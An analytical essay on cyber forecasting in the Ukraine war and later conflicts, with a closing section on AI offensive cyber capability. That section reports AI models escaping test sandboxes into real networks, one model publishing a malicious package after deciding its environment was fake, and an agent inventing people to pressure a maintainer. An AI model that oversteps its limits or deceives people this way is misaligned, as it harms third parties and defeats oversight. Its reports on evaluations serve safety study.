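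Forecasters also neglected the record of past attacks. By January 2022, hackers had caused two blackouts in Ukraine, and both had ended within hours. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from so short a record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. This gives a one in four chance that the next blackout would last longer. Replacing 0.6 with 0.25 in the alarmed forecast lowers the total from 30% to about 13%, and requires no special knowledge of Russia or Ukraine.

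Healey's objection that an invasion might break the pattern was only partly right. CSIS found that cyberattacks became more frequent after the invasion but not more severe, and concluded that past patterns are among the best guides to future attacks.

Vague language made these errors harder to notice. Lin complained that people used "cyber-attack" for both spying and sabotage, which made extensive spying look like an attack. Courtney and Wilson wrote of a "massive" use of cyber tools, which could mean anything from a wave of wiper malware to a national blackout.

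Overconfidence probably contributed too. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports 63,130 probability judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time, so the officials were especially prone to believe false statements. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question.

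Errors of this size compound when a forecast depends on several steps all happening. Someone who gives each of four steps a 90% chance will put the chance of all four at 66%. If each step really has only a 57% chance, the chance of all four is about 11%.

The officials in Friedman's study answered short surveys, mostly about current facts, so the results measure their intuitions rather than the quality of carefully reviewed assessments. Friedman also cites a study of 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts, which were underconfident. The cyber forecasters of 2022 gave no probabilities, so nobody can show that they were as overconfident as Friedman's officials.

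People who raise false alarms also suffer little for it. *What Analysts Missed Before Russia's Invasion*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, complained that journalists still quoted many of the analysts who had been most wrong about the war. Some people may even benefit from alarm. A 2011 article by Jerry Brito and Tate Watkins on threat inflation in cybersecurity, listed in a Cato Institute bibliography, drew attention to the interests of government bodies and companies in the field. Planners also did not want to miss a threat again. Lin cites the political scientist Robert Mandel, who linked American worst-case planning after 2001 to the belief that intelligence agencies had underestimated al-Qaeda.

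Warnings, though, can reasonably produce many false alarms. Suppose preparing for an attack costs $1 million and would prevent $20 million of damage. Preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above 5%, and an official who warns at exactly that level will raise, on average, 19 false alarms for every real one. There is still a limit, because people learn to ignore officials who warn too often, as Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner (2024) point out in *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021*. The error is to read a warning issued at 5% as a forecast that the attack will probably happen.

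### Did the warnings defeat themselves?

A warning can look wrong because people acted on it and prevented what it described. There is some evidence that this happened in Ukraine. Gustafson and colleagues argue that early warning of the invasion gave Western governments time to equip and train Ukrainian forces. According to War on the Rocks, the United States and Britain sent their cyber teams because they feared a strike on critical infrastructure. American specialists then reportedly removed destructive malware from the Ukrainian railway's networks, and Ukraine's parliament changed the law on cloud storage a week before the invasion.

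However, much of what limited the damage existed before the warnings, such as the many internet providers and the hand-operated substations. The government also did not act as if it fully believed the warnings. Gustafson and colleagues report that Zelensky's administration thought until the last moment that Russia was bluffing or would not dare to invade.

The Viasat attack is a useful test of whether warnings and preparation limited the harm, because neither stopped the attack. It succeeded technically, yet Ukraine's army still held Kyiv and the harm stayed limited.

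Forecasters whose predicted attack never came can claim that their warning prevented it. That claim is credible only when someone can identify a specific attack that a specific precaution stopped. The best candidate is the removal of the railway malware, which may have mattered a great deal to people fleeing the war, but there is no sign that it prevented a national blackout. A careful forecaster would also have allowed for the preparations, which were partly public.

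### The same mistake about the army

Experts also overestimated Russia's army, which suggests that the two errors shared causes. CSIS's 2024 study *The Russia-Ukraine War*, by Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien, concluded that experts "grossly overestimated" Russian military capabilities and predicted a quick, decisive war with remarkable certainty. Analysts had written at length about Russia's new weapons and sophisticated doctrine but very little about corruption or logistics. Major think tanks had published fewer than five reports on a possible war from Ukraine's point of view, and almost none of the analysts had specialised in Ukraine. Most of the alarming cyber forecasts likewise described what Russia might do but included little about how Ukraine would cope.

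The historian Hew Strachan connected the two errors in a foreword to the study, excerpted by NIPP (2024), an American policy institute. He argued that Americans had assumed Russia would fight as they would, a mistake known as mirror-imaging. They expected it to open with cyberattacks and an air campaign of "shock and awe", a phrase from American doctrine that described what the United States had done in Iraq in 2003.

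Russia's actual failures also had common causes. According to CSIS's *Russia's Ill-Fated Invasion of Ukraine*, poor planning, logistical problems and low readiness hurt its air, ground, cyber and naval operations. A forecaster who had recognised how badly Russia was preparing for the war would have lowered both forecasts.

But the two errors did not always go together, because confidence in Russia's army could be a reason to doubt that its hackers would matter. Alperovitch, for example, expected little from cyberattacks partly because he thought Putin needed ground forces to impose his will. The errors also differed in how people used the evidence, since analysts relied too much on the army's apparent successes in Crimea and Syria, while people who feared a cyber catastrophe relied too little on the hackers' record of short blackouts.

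The article in The Cipher Brief notes that American generals also overrated the Iraqi and Afghan forces they had trained, so the problem isn't simply that experts exaggerate every enemy. They may just be bad at judging how well any force will fight. The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024) adds that wars are inherently hard to predict. This is a fair excuse for the experts' mistakes, but they should have been less certain.

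The errors also had opposite effects on policy. Fear of Russian hackers brought cyber specialists to Ukraine. According to CSIS, pessimism about Ukraine's army discouraged Western governments from sending weapons before the invasion, because many experts thought Ukraine would lose before the weapons could help. An exaggerated threat can therefore lead people to prepare or to give up, depending on whether they think preparing would help.

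### A ranking

The boldest prediction was that cyberattacks would black out Ukraine, cut its communications or break its will to fight. It probably failed mainly because Russia's capacity was limited. Such an effect would have required many successful attacks close together, and Russia could not keep up even its opening pace. Microsoft, Mandiant and Ukrainian officials all noticed the decline, which began before most of the foreign help had arrived.

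Institutional resilience is a close second among the causes, and for the power grid it may be the largest. Engineers ended the blackouts of 2015 and 2016 within hours. Resilience would have limited the damage from a few more Russian attacks, though perhaps not from dozens at once.

Russia's priorities rank third among the causes of the error in predictions about Ukraine. Missiles made cyberattacks less valuable, but Sandworm kept attacking the power grid. For predictions of attacks on NATO countries in 2022, Russia's priorities rank first, because Russia seems to have hardly tried to carry out such attacks.

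Adaptive defence is the hardest cause to rank. It would come fourth based on the publicly known cases, but the public seldom hears about attacks that defenders stop early. If Ukraine or its partners disclose many more cases like the one in April 2022, defence could rank first. Overestimating what Russian hackers could do in a single attack probably contributed least to the error, since they did disable a satellite network on the first day of the invasion and a national mobile operator later.

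Forecasters' errors of method explain why they overlooked these causes, so the errors don't belong in the same ranking. The most damaging error was probably treating what Russia could do as what it was likely to do. By January 2022, forecasters could have known that blackouts caused by hackers had been short, that each had taken a long time to prepare, and that Russia had plenty of missiles.

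## Did later wars repeat the pattern?

One war is weak evidence for ranking causes, since Russia or Ukraine may have been unusual. Three later conflicts allow a rough check. Israel fought Iran for twelve days in June 2025, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites near the end. American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas on 3 January 2026. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026.

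### Israel and Iran, June 2025

Israel's air strikes began on 13 June. Four days later, a cyberattack destroyed data at two large Iranian banks, Sepah and Pasargad. Iran International's *Wartime cyberattack wiped data from two major Iranian banks, expert says* (2025) reports a post by an engineer at the banking software company Dotin. According to the post, Sepah's main data centre had gone offline, and the engineers found the same damage at the backup site.

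They fell back on a portable data centre in a suitcase, which can briefly process card payments without the main network. Pasargad had already installed one and restored limited services within two days. Sepah, which had not, needed three days to restore basic card payments from partial offline backups and did not fully recover until 27 June, three days after the ceasefire. Iran International wrote in mid-July that online banking and cash machines at both banks had barely worked "until recently", so customers may have waited longer than the engineer's dates suggest. Sepah pays Iran's soldiers, but many civilians also lost access to their money, according to an Iranian security expert quoted in Kurdistan24's *Predatory Sparrow Hackers Wage Cyberwar on Iran's Financial Infrastructure, WIRED Reports*.

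A group called Predatory Sparrow claimed responsibility for the attack on Sepah. An analyst at the cryptocurrency-tracking company Elliptic told Fortune (2025) that the group had repeatedly been linked to Israeli operatives. On 18 June, the group attacked Nobitex, an exchange that handles about 87% of Iran's cryptocurrency trading. The hackers moved about $90 million to "burn" addresses, from which nobody can retrieve it. Nobitex said it had lost only funds in wallets connected to the internet, but a source in Iran International's *Hackers targeted officials active on Iranian crypto exchange, source says* (2025) said the hackers had also reached offline wallets.

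These attacks were expensive but had no visible effect on the war. Derek Ray, a US Air Force officer who compared several recent conflicts for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, concluded that cyberattacks had again achieved less than people feared. Ray also noted that Israel, unlike Russia, launched no major cyberattack before its air strikes, apparently to keep the strikes secret.

The public forecasts were about Iranian retaliation. On 22 June the Department of Homeland Security's *NTAS Bulletin* (2025) said that pro-Iranian hacktivists, meaning politically motivated volunteers, were "likely" to carry out low-level attacks on American networks, but only that hackers affiliated with the Iranian government "may" attack. Eight days later, CISA's *Iranian Cyber Actors May Target Vulnerable US Networks and Entities of Interest* reported no sign of a coordinated Iranian campaign in the United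 States.

Good Judgment Open's *Will the US publicly accuse Iran of committing an act of cyberwar* (2025) asked about a substantially destructive attack on critical infrastructure before the end of the year. The 58 forecasters finished at 11%, which was high for the last day, and the question resolved No, for a Brier score of 0.012. The rules excluded tampering with water systems unless it killed or seriously injured people, so a No did not rule out the kind of attack Iran was later suspected of.

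### The lights of Caracas

After the raid on Caracas, President Donald Trump said the city's lights had been "largely turned off due to a certain expertise that we have". Unnamed officials then told the New York Times that a cyberattack had caused the blackout. According to *Why I’m withholding certainty that “precise” US cyber-op disrupted Venezuelan electricity* (Goodin, 2026), they said most residents lost power for a few minutes, but some neighbourhoods near the base where Maduro was seized lost it for three days.

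The visible evidence suggests that physical damage caused the outages. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes videos and photographs of bullet holes, wrecked equipment and oil leaks at substations. At least three substations had significant damage, and specialists who reviewed the material said this damage could explain the outages by itself. A Venezuelan engineer whose team was in the country said there was no widespread blackout and that the affected areas lost power for a couple of hours. Neither the Pentagon nor US Cyber Command had confirmed that hackers cut the power.

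Official statements since then have credited hackers with less specific achievements. In April the head of Cyber Command told senators that the command had integrated "cyber effects and intelligence" with the mission, but did not mention the blackout (Rudd, 2026, *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*). In September the CIA's deputy director credited the agency's hackers with intelligence that helped to locate Maduro (Matishak, 2026, *CIA official touts agency’s Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela’s Maduro*). It is therefore fairly well established that hackers gathered intelligence for the mission, though the evidence comes from people taking credit for it. The claim that a cyberattack caused the blackout is plausible but unproven.

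Louise Marie Hurel, in RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity*, argues that even a blackout caused by a cyberattack would not explain the raid's success. US forces needed to disable air defences, which they could do by jamming or bombing. Venezuela's grid had also been failing for years, so a blackout there would be weak evidence of what a cyberattack could do to a well-maintained grid. Hurel is similarly cautious about a cyberattack in December 2025 that took down the website of Venezuela's state oil company and reportedly suspended deliveries. The company blamed the United States, but independent researchers had not confirmed US involvement.

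Two months after the raid, *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026) listed the Caracas blackout as an established result of cyber operations, though that is still in doubt. The evidence is stronger for the October 2022 blackout in Ukraine, because Mandiant could describe how Sandworm caused it. Forecasters who want a base rate for blackouts caused by hackers should count the Ukrainian case and leave Caracas out until similar evidence appears.

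### The opening hours of the 2026 war

Nextgov's *How Cyber Command contributed to Operation Epic Fury against Iran* (2026) reports that General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, described Cyber Command and Space Command as among the "first movers". He said they had disrupted Iranian communications and sensor networks.

Uren adds details from the Financial Times, which cited unnamed sources. Israel had spent years hacking into Tehran's traffic cameras and mobile networks. It used this access to confirm that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was meeting senior officials as planned. Hackers then disrupted phones near the compound to keep his bodyguards from receiving a warning, and air strikes killed him. A popular prayer app also sent its users messages urging soldiers to lay down their weapons.

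About four hours into the attack, Iran was cut off from most of the internet. Uren blames the Iranian government, which has often responded to unrest by cutting access. Nikita Shah, in CSIS's *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict*, considers the cause unclear. Uren suspects that successful hacking limits itself, because a victim who is losing badly may disconnect. The cameras also became less useful once the bombing started, because officials abandoned the routines Israel had been watching.

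Later attacks inside Iran are harder to assess. The security company SentinelOne's midyear review, *Iran War Cyber Threat Landscape*, describes two officially reported disruptions of Iranian banking in June 2026. The first, on 14 June, hit communications infrastructure shared by four banks. The second disrupted card payments at three of them nine days later. Nobody has publicly identified the attackers. SentinelOne thinks the scale of such outages can reflect dependence on shared systems as much as the attackers' skill, which was also true of the Kyivstar outage. Iran's 88-day internet shutdown hid much of what happened there, so SentinelOne treats the known incidents as a minimum.

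### Iran's response

On the first day of the war, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) judged that Iran would "very likely" respond with its cyber programme. The Centre defines "very likely" as 75 to 89%, so this is one of the few official forecasts that can be scored. Iran did respond, which gives a Brier score between 0.01 and 0.06. But the forecast didn't specify a level of damage, so even a minor attack would have made it correct.

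Many analysts had expected more from Iran's state hackers. On 4 March, ThaiCERT's *Cyber Tensions Rise as Hacktivist Activity Surges Following Iran Strikes* (2026) reported a surge in hacktivism but no large attacks by them, "contrary to earlier expectations". Shah wrote soon afterwards that Iran's cyber operations were unlikely to change the course of the war.

By then Iran had carried out its best-documented attack. On 11 March hackers disrupted ordering, manufacturing and shipping at Stryker, an American medical technology company. A group called Handala claimed responsibility, and the US Justice Department said Iran's intelligence ministry controlled the website where the group made the claim. The Cipher Brief reports that the hackers wiped nearly 80,000 devices and that the disruption materially affected Stryker's quarterly earnings. Stryker confirmed the disruption but not Handala's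 figures for the damage.

On 7 April, which Cyble gives as the date of a provisional ceasefire, six US agencies warned that Iran-affiliated hackers were attacking industrial controllers connected directly to the internet. The hackers had altered the controllers' files and operators' displays at water, energy and government sites. In several cases, this disrupted operations and cost the victims money. SentinelOne considers this the strongest public evidence of wartime Iranian attacks on US industrial equipment.

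The attacks on water systems then spread. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that hackers had hit systems in Minnesota by 31 July and that investigators believed Iran was probably responsible, although intelligence agencies had reached no definite conclusion. CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* put the total at 12 or more states and 100 municipalities. A group believed to be linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed the attacks, but the US government had not confirmed the claim.

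In June Handala said it could have interrupted California Water Service's supply. The material it published was evidence of access to billing data and a positioning system used by field crews, but not of control over the water. SentinelOne therefore recommends checking such claims by asking for separate evidence that hackers saw a control screen, that they could change a setting, that the change affected the process, and that it had real-world consequences.

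### Did the hackers use AI?

Two days into the war, Fortune (2026) asked whether Iranian hackers might use AI against critical infrastructure. Very little public evidence has emerged since. SentinelOne reports that at least one of Handala's wiping scripts was probably written with AI help. It also thinks Iranian hackers are likely using AI to speed up coding, translation and impersonation, without taking on new kinds of mission. The Middle East Institute reports that Iran used AI-generated messages in June 2025 to pose as demoralised Israelis, apparently with limited reach. That was propaganda rather than hacking. General Rudd told senators that Cyber Command's AI pilot projects were already affecting operations, but he did not connect them with Iran or Venezuela.

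A single script could change how one forecast is scored. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) asked about infrastructure in the G20 countries before 1 July 2026. Its 67 forecasters gave a final probability of 4%, and the question resolved No on the day it closed, for a Brier score of 0.0016. The controller attacks announced in April appear to meet the conditions on disruption and state involvement, so the answer depended on whether they also met the condition on AI. The rules accepted any attack that a credible source described as "AI-assisted". SentinelOne did not link the script to a particular attack. If someone traces it to an attack that disrupted American infrastructure before July, the answer should arguably have been Yes, and the score would be 0.92.

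### The comparison with Ukraine

| Attacker and target | Forecast | Outcome | Duration | Quality of evidence | AI in the hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel-linked hackers on Iran, June 2025 | No prominent one | Data destroyed at two banks; $90 million in cryptocurrency lost | Days to weeks for the banks; permanent for the money | Good on damage, weaker on who did it | None reported |
| Iran on the US, after June 2025 | Low-level attacks likely; 11% for a destructive one | No coordinated campaign seen by 30 June | None to measure | Fair for large attacks, poor for small ones | None reported |
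| US on Venezuela, January 2026 | None; the raid was a surprise | Intelligence on Maduro; possibly a blackout | Minutes to three days, by conflicting accounts | Fair on spying, poor on the blackout | None reported |
| US and Israel on Iran, from February 2026 | No prominent one | Leaders located; communications disrupted | Mostly the first hours | Officials and unnamed sources | None reported |
| Iran on the US and Israel, from February 2026 | 75 to 89% for some response; many expected a major one | Stryker disrupted; controllers and water systems attacked | Months, with attacks increasing | Good on Stryker and the April warning, weaker on later water attacks | One script, probably |

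These cases are not independent tests, because the same three countries account for nearly all of the hacking.

The early peak in Ukraine recurred only in the American and Israeli attacks of 2026. In June 2025, the major cyberattacks on Iran came several days after the first air strikes. Iran's own attacks in 2026 started weak and grew. Aybars Tuncdogan, writing for the Modern War Institute, attributes the difference to preparation. The United States and Israel had built up access over years, while Iran had to do much of that work during the war, against defenders who were already looking for intruders. Tuncdogan argues that fear of retaliation may have kept Iran from a deadly attack on the United States but cannot explain why it achieved so little against Israel, with which it was already exchanging missiles. Shah adds that bombing and the internet shutdown may have damaged Iran's ability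 to launch attacks.

An early peak therefore seems typical of attackers who stockpile access and choose when the war starts. For other attackers, a quiet first week is poor evidence that the danger has passed. Iran could also keep going because exposed controllers with weak passwords take little preparation to attack. In the terms used for Russia's capacity, Iran had a small stock of valuable accesses but a steady flow of easily obtained ones.

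Short, well-prepared operations achieved more than Iran's long campaign. The phone disruption near Khamenei's compound had to last only as long as the air strike, so the speed of repairs did not matter. Ukraine's resilience limited Russian attacks because Russia needed the damage to last. But the hacking in Tehran supported an air strike, and it was the bombs that killed people. The known examples also come largely from the winning side, which had little reason to publicise its failures.

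Iran chose softer civilian targets, such as a medical supplier and small water utilities. Shah thinks it valued their symbolism and wanted to pressure the public. But stronger attackers also hit civilians. The attack on Bank Sepah cut off ordinary customers, and Russia disabled a mobile network and railway ticket sales. The attackers differed more clearly in how well protected their targets were. Iran mostly got into equipment that its owners had left exposed, while the hackers who attacked Sepah destroyed a main data centre and its backup together.

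Iran's choice of targets also fits the idea that missiles make hacking less valuable. Iran could fire missiles at Israel but not at the American mainland, where hacking was one of its few ways to do damage. Its best-documented cyberattacks were on American targets. But Israel's cyber defences could also explain this pattern, and Israeli victims may have disclosed less.

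## Which of the limits seen in Ukraine does AI loosen?

Hackers made little confirmed use of AI in the wars of 2025 and 2026, so evidence about its effect has to come from tests and from other break-ins. Companies and governments test new AI models on simulated networks, and a few real break-ins have involved AI agents. These are models that use software tools over many steps without a person directing each one. The evidence is good on whether AI can get into a computer system, but much weaker on how much damage an attacker can then do.

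Test scores can overstate or understate what people can do with a model. Testers usually switch off the filters that block misuse, so an ordinary customer could not get the same results from the same model. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which can make them look more capable than they are. But AISI also limits how much computing a model may use in each test, and expects that recent models would do better with more.

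### Skilled labour

Russia's cyber forces were too small for the war they were fighting. AI eases that kind of shortage because an attacker can run many copies of a model at once, each doing work that used to need a trained person.

In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published a report on an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people made only four to six important decisions in each operation. People still had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as secret. The hackers were after data, and Anthropic reported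 no destruction.

Newer models need less help. AISI built a simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", that an attacker can take over completely in 32 steps. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The next month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported that a newer version of the model finished in six of ten.

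AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that the best models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown about sixfold per year. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate estimate of 5.7 months by Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals for comparison. Mythos Preview then beat AISI's trend. It succeeded in every attempt at the six longest tasks, which take experts 8 to 12 hours. Six tasks are too few to establish a new trend, but they show that AISI is running out of tasks hard enough to measure the best models.

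Cyberattacks by AI models are getting cheaper too. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would cost about a third as much per successful attack as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, if both models had the same price per unit of text.

Defenders are also short of skilled people, and AI helps them less than one might expect. Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications* describes a British pilot in which government teams used advanced models to search public government code for weaknesses. *Putting frontier AI to the test* (2026), by the testing company Intertek, appears to discuss the same pilot. It reports that the model produced so many false alarms and doubtful findings that they overwhelmed security teams unless experts sorted them first. An attacker can try each suspected flaw to see whether it works,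 but a defender who changes working software because of a false alarm may break it.

### Time to gain access

Sandworm spent at least six months inside Ukraine's power companies before the 2015 blackout. AI can now break into some corporate networks on its own, which should shorten this work. But a wartime attacker needs access to particular targets, and AI still fails to break into the best-protected ones.

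"The Last Ones" was an easy target in one respect, because the model began with access to the network. AISI's newer range, "Zero Energy", is harder. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a corporate network whose design had passed a security review and had no deliberate way in, so the models had to find their own attack path. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated technical problem stopped the twelfth, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

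Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware and found them harder to attack. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds that most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and that neither model solved any in the top category.

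Attackers also have to stay hidden. On Irregular's smaller tests of single skills, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% success at finding and exploiting flaws but only 52% at evading detection. Ukraine stopped Sandworm in April 2022 because people were watching the network and could react. AISI's first two ranges had no such defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alarms.

Accidents in 2026 provided evidence from real networks. In July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private collections of code.

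The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into three real organisations in six of those runs. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. The models got in by basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed. In the worst case, the model obtained passwords and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data.

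Comparing these break-ins with Sandworm's six months doesn't show that AI has made a blackout quick to prepare, because Sandworm used most of that time to learn how the substations worked, and the AI agents had nothing comparable to learn. The agents were also freer to pick easy victims. One of Anthropic's models scanned about 9,000 targets before it got into a single company, through well-known weaknesses such as a debug page left open to the internet. A military hacker who needs to get into a particular power company's control room can't switch to an easier target.

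All of these intrusions ended with access or stolen data, and nobody reported that the agents had destroyed anything. On office computers, an intruder with full control of a server can usually erase it, so AI that speeds up access also speeds up wiper attacks like those of February 2022. But an intruder who gains access to a power grid's network still has to do most of the work needed to disrupt the grid.

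Defenders can use the same models to search their own networks for gaps before an enemy does. AISI, for example, has used advanced models to look for mistakes in the setup of its own research platform. But many organisations never look for gaps, and a defender has to find and close nearly all of them.

### The supply of new tools

Russia began the war with a stock of wiper malware and access to networks it had already broken into, and it could not replace them quickly enough. AI makes both easier to replace.

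OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI's experts tested this by asking Astra to break into a widely used web browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised the work for safety but gave Astra no ideas. Astra had the programs' source code and could run up to 64 helper agents.

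Astra found several unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then realised that the copy they had supplied lacked some of the protections in the public version, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack. Astra took less than 12 hours on the operating system. Irregular's tests also found unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, including one that let anybody read and change data in a widely used database system without logging in.

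These results are hard to reconcile with Irregular's finding that no fully hardened target was compromised, because OpenAI also describes the browser and operating system in its tests as hardened. The two may have used "hardened" differently, and OpenAI has not named the products. It seems safe to conclude that Astra can defeat some strong protections, but not that it can defeat all of them.

New models do not all improve at the same skills. According to Anthropic, its Claude Opus 5 became better at finding flaws but remained well behind its more specialised Mythos 5 at exploiting them. That combination would suit defenders, who need to find flaws more than they need to exploit them. Anthropic later reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released.

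A bigger supply of unknown flaws might not have helped Russia much in 2022. Its hackers mostly got in with stolen passwords and flaws that were already public, and their wipers were often simple. Russia had a greater shortage of usable access to the right networks and of people to prepare it, and AI helps with that as well. The attacker in the invented example prepared one access a week and soon had to slow down to one attack a week. If AI raised the supply to ten a week, the attacker could keep up ten attacks a week for as long as there were suitable targets, and would no longer need a large arsenal built up in secret to sustain a long campaign.

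AI can also help defenders repair software. After the tests, OpenAI had Astra write reports and fixes for the flaws it had found, and passed the findings to the products' developers. A more ambitious approach is to prove that a whole class of flaw is absent. In formal verification, a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program has some property for every input the proof covers. Such proofs have traditionally taken experts years. The proof for seL4, a well-known operating system core, took 20 person-years.

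AI could make this take much less work, because a model can write the proof and a computer can check it. A proof might show, for example, that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. That would remove a common source of attacks, but only for inputs up to that size. It would not stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password, as many of Russia's hackers did.

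### Knowledge of industrial systems

An attacker who wants to cause a blackout must understand equipment that few hackers have used and that differs from site to site. AI has begun to loosen this limit, but the evidence comes from simulations.

AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", is an industrial network. In April 2026 Mythos Preview failed to complete it. The model got stuck on the ordinary computers, so the test did not show how well it could handle industrial equipment. The version AISI tested the next month was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

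Three successes show that a model can do the task, at least on a small, undefended network, but not that it could black out a region. A real power company has operators who notice when a screen behaves oddly, devices that disconnect lines automatically, and years of undocumented changes. The attacker would also need several substations to fail together.

Makers of industrial devices rarely publish their source code, but AI models have become very good at working out what a program does without it. One test in the Astra system card uses 262 programs built from 19 private projects, including device firmware and network protocols. Astra fully solved 99.2% of them within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With this kind of help, Sandworm might have caught the malware error that spoiled its 2016 attack on the relays near Kyiv.

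But much of what Sandworm needed to know was not in any program, such as which breakers fed which districts, how operators worked and what backup power they had. An AI agent could read a stolen manual or network diagram far faster than a person, but it would first have to find one, and some of what engineers know is not written down. There is still no well-documented case in which AI carried out the part of an attack that caused physical damage.

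Defenders of industrial systems have mostly gained research tools so far. UKRI's *AI chatbot to help cybersecurity teams protect infrastructure* describes ICSThreatQA, a University of Warwick assistant that specialises in industrial control systems. DIGIT reports that researchers at the Alan Turing Institute are developing Smoke and Mirrors, which will use AI to imitate an industrial network. The imitation should trigger malware that activates only when it detects real equipment, so that researchers can see what it does without endangering a plant. Owners of industrial systems have one lasting advantage over attackers, which is that they already have the diagrams and the engineers.

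### Control over spread

Fear of another NotPetya may have made Russia more careful in 2022. AI agents add another way to lose control of a cyberattack, because they may attack targets that nobody chose.

Anthropic's review contains the clearest example. In a test scenario, setup instructions for an invented company's programmers told them to install a package that did not exist from a real public software library. The model, Mythos 5, wrote a malicious package and published it under that name so that the invented company's computers would install it. The library was on the open internet, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran the package in about an hour. One belonged to a security company that the model had no prior information about. The package sent that company's passwords back to the model, which used them to get further into the company's systems.

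Early in the run, the model noted in its written reasoning that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet connection was real. It then dismissed this possibility, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, which it took as a sign that the environment was fake. More caution in the code would not have prevented this error, since the model was wrong about whether its environment was real.

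AISI had a similar experience the same month, in a test where it had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 actions outside the test's limits, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but warned that in several cases only an alert human had prevented the agent from succeeding.

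During the same episode as the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents also breached the company's internal systems and were able to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring. A military that used such agents against an enemy would have to worry that they might breach its own networks too.

AI could also improve control. A careful attacker could have a model test malware on a copy of the internet's common software before releasing it. Sandworm did little such testing for NotPetya. Clearer instructions would also help. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had specified which systems were part of the exercise. Its newest model stopped without being told to once it had identified a target as real.

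The evidence on whether newer models stay within limits is mixed. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks and found that Astra triggered about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But AISI found that, in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. The tests measured different kinds of behaviour, so both results may be right. For an attacker who cares about bystanders, there is no good evidence yet that AI makes a fast and powerful attack easier to contain.

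### Coordination

Russia had trouble coordinating its hackers with one another and with its army. AI should help more with the first problem than with the second.

Agents working from a shared plan would be less likely to get in each other's way, as separate Sandworm teams may have done in the October 2022 blackout. OpenAI's tests relied on dozens of agents working together for many hours. AISI's agents cooperated without being told to. One left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to use the accounts and files it had left behind, which later agents found and used.

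This kind of cooperation also creates risks for the attacker. Those messages were public, so a defender could have read them, blocked the accounts or left false instructions.

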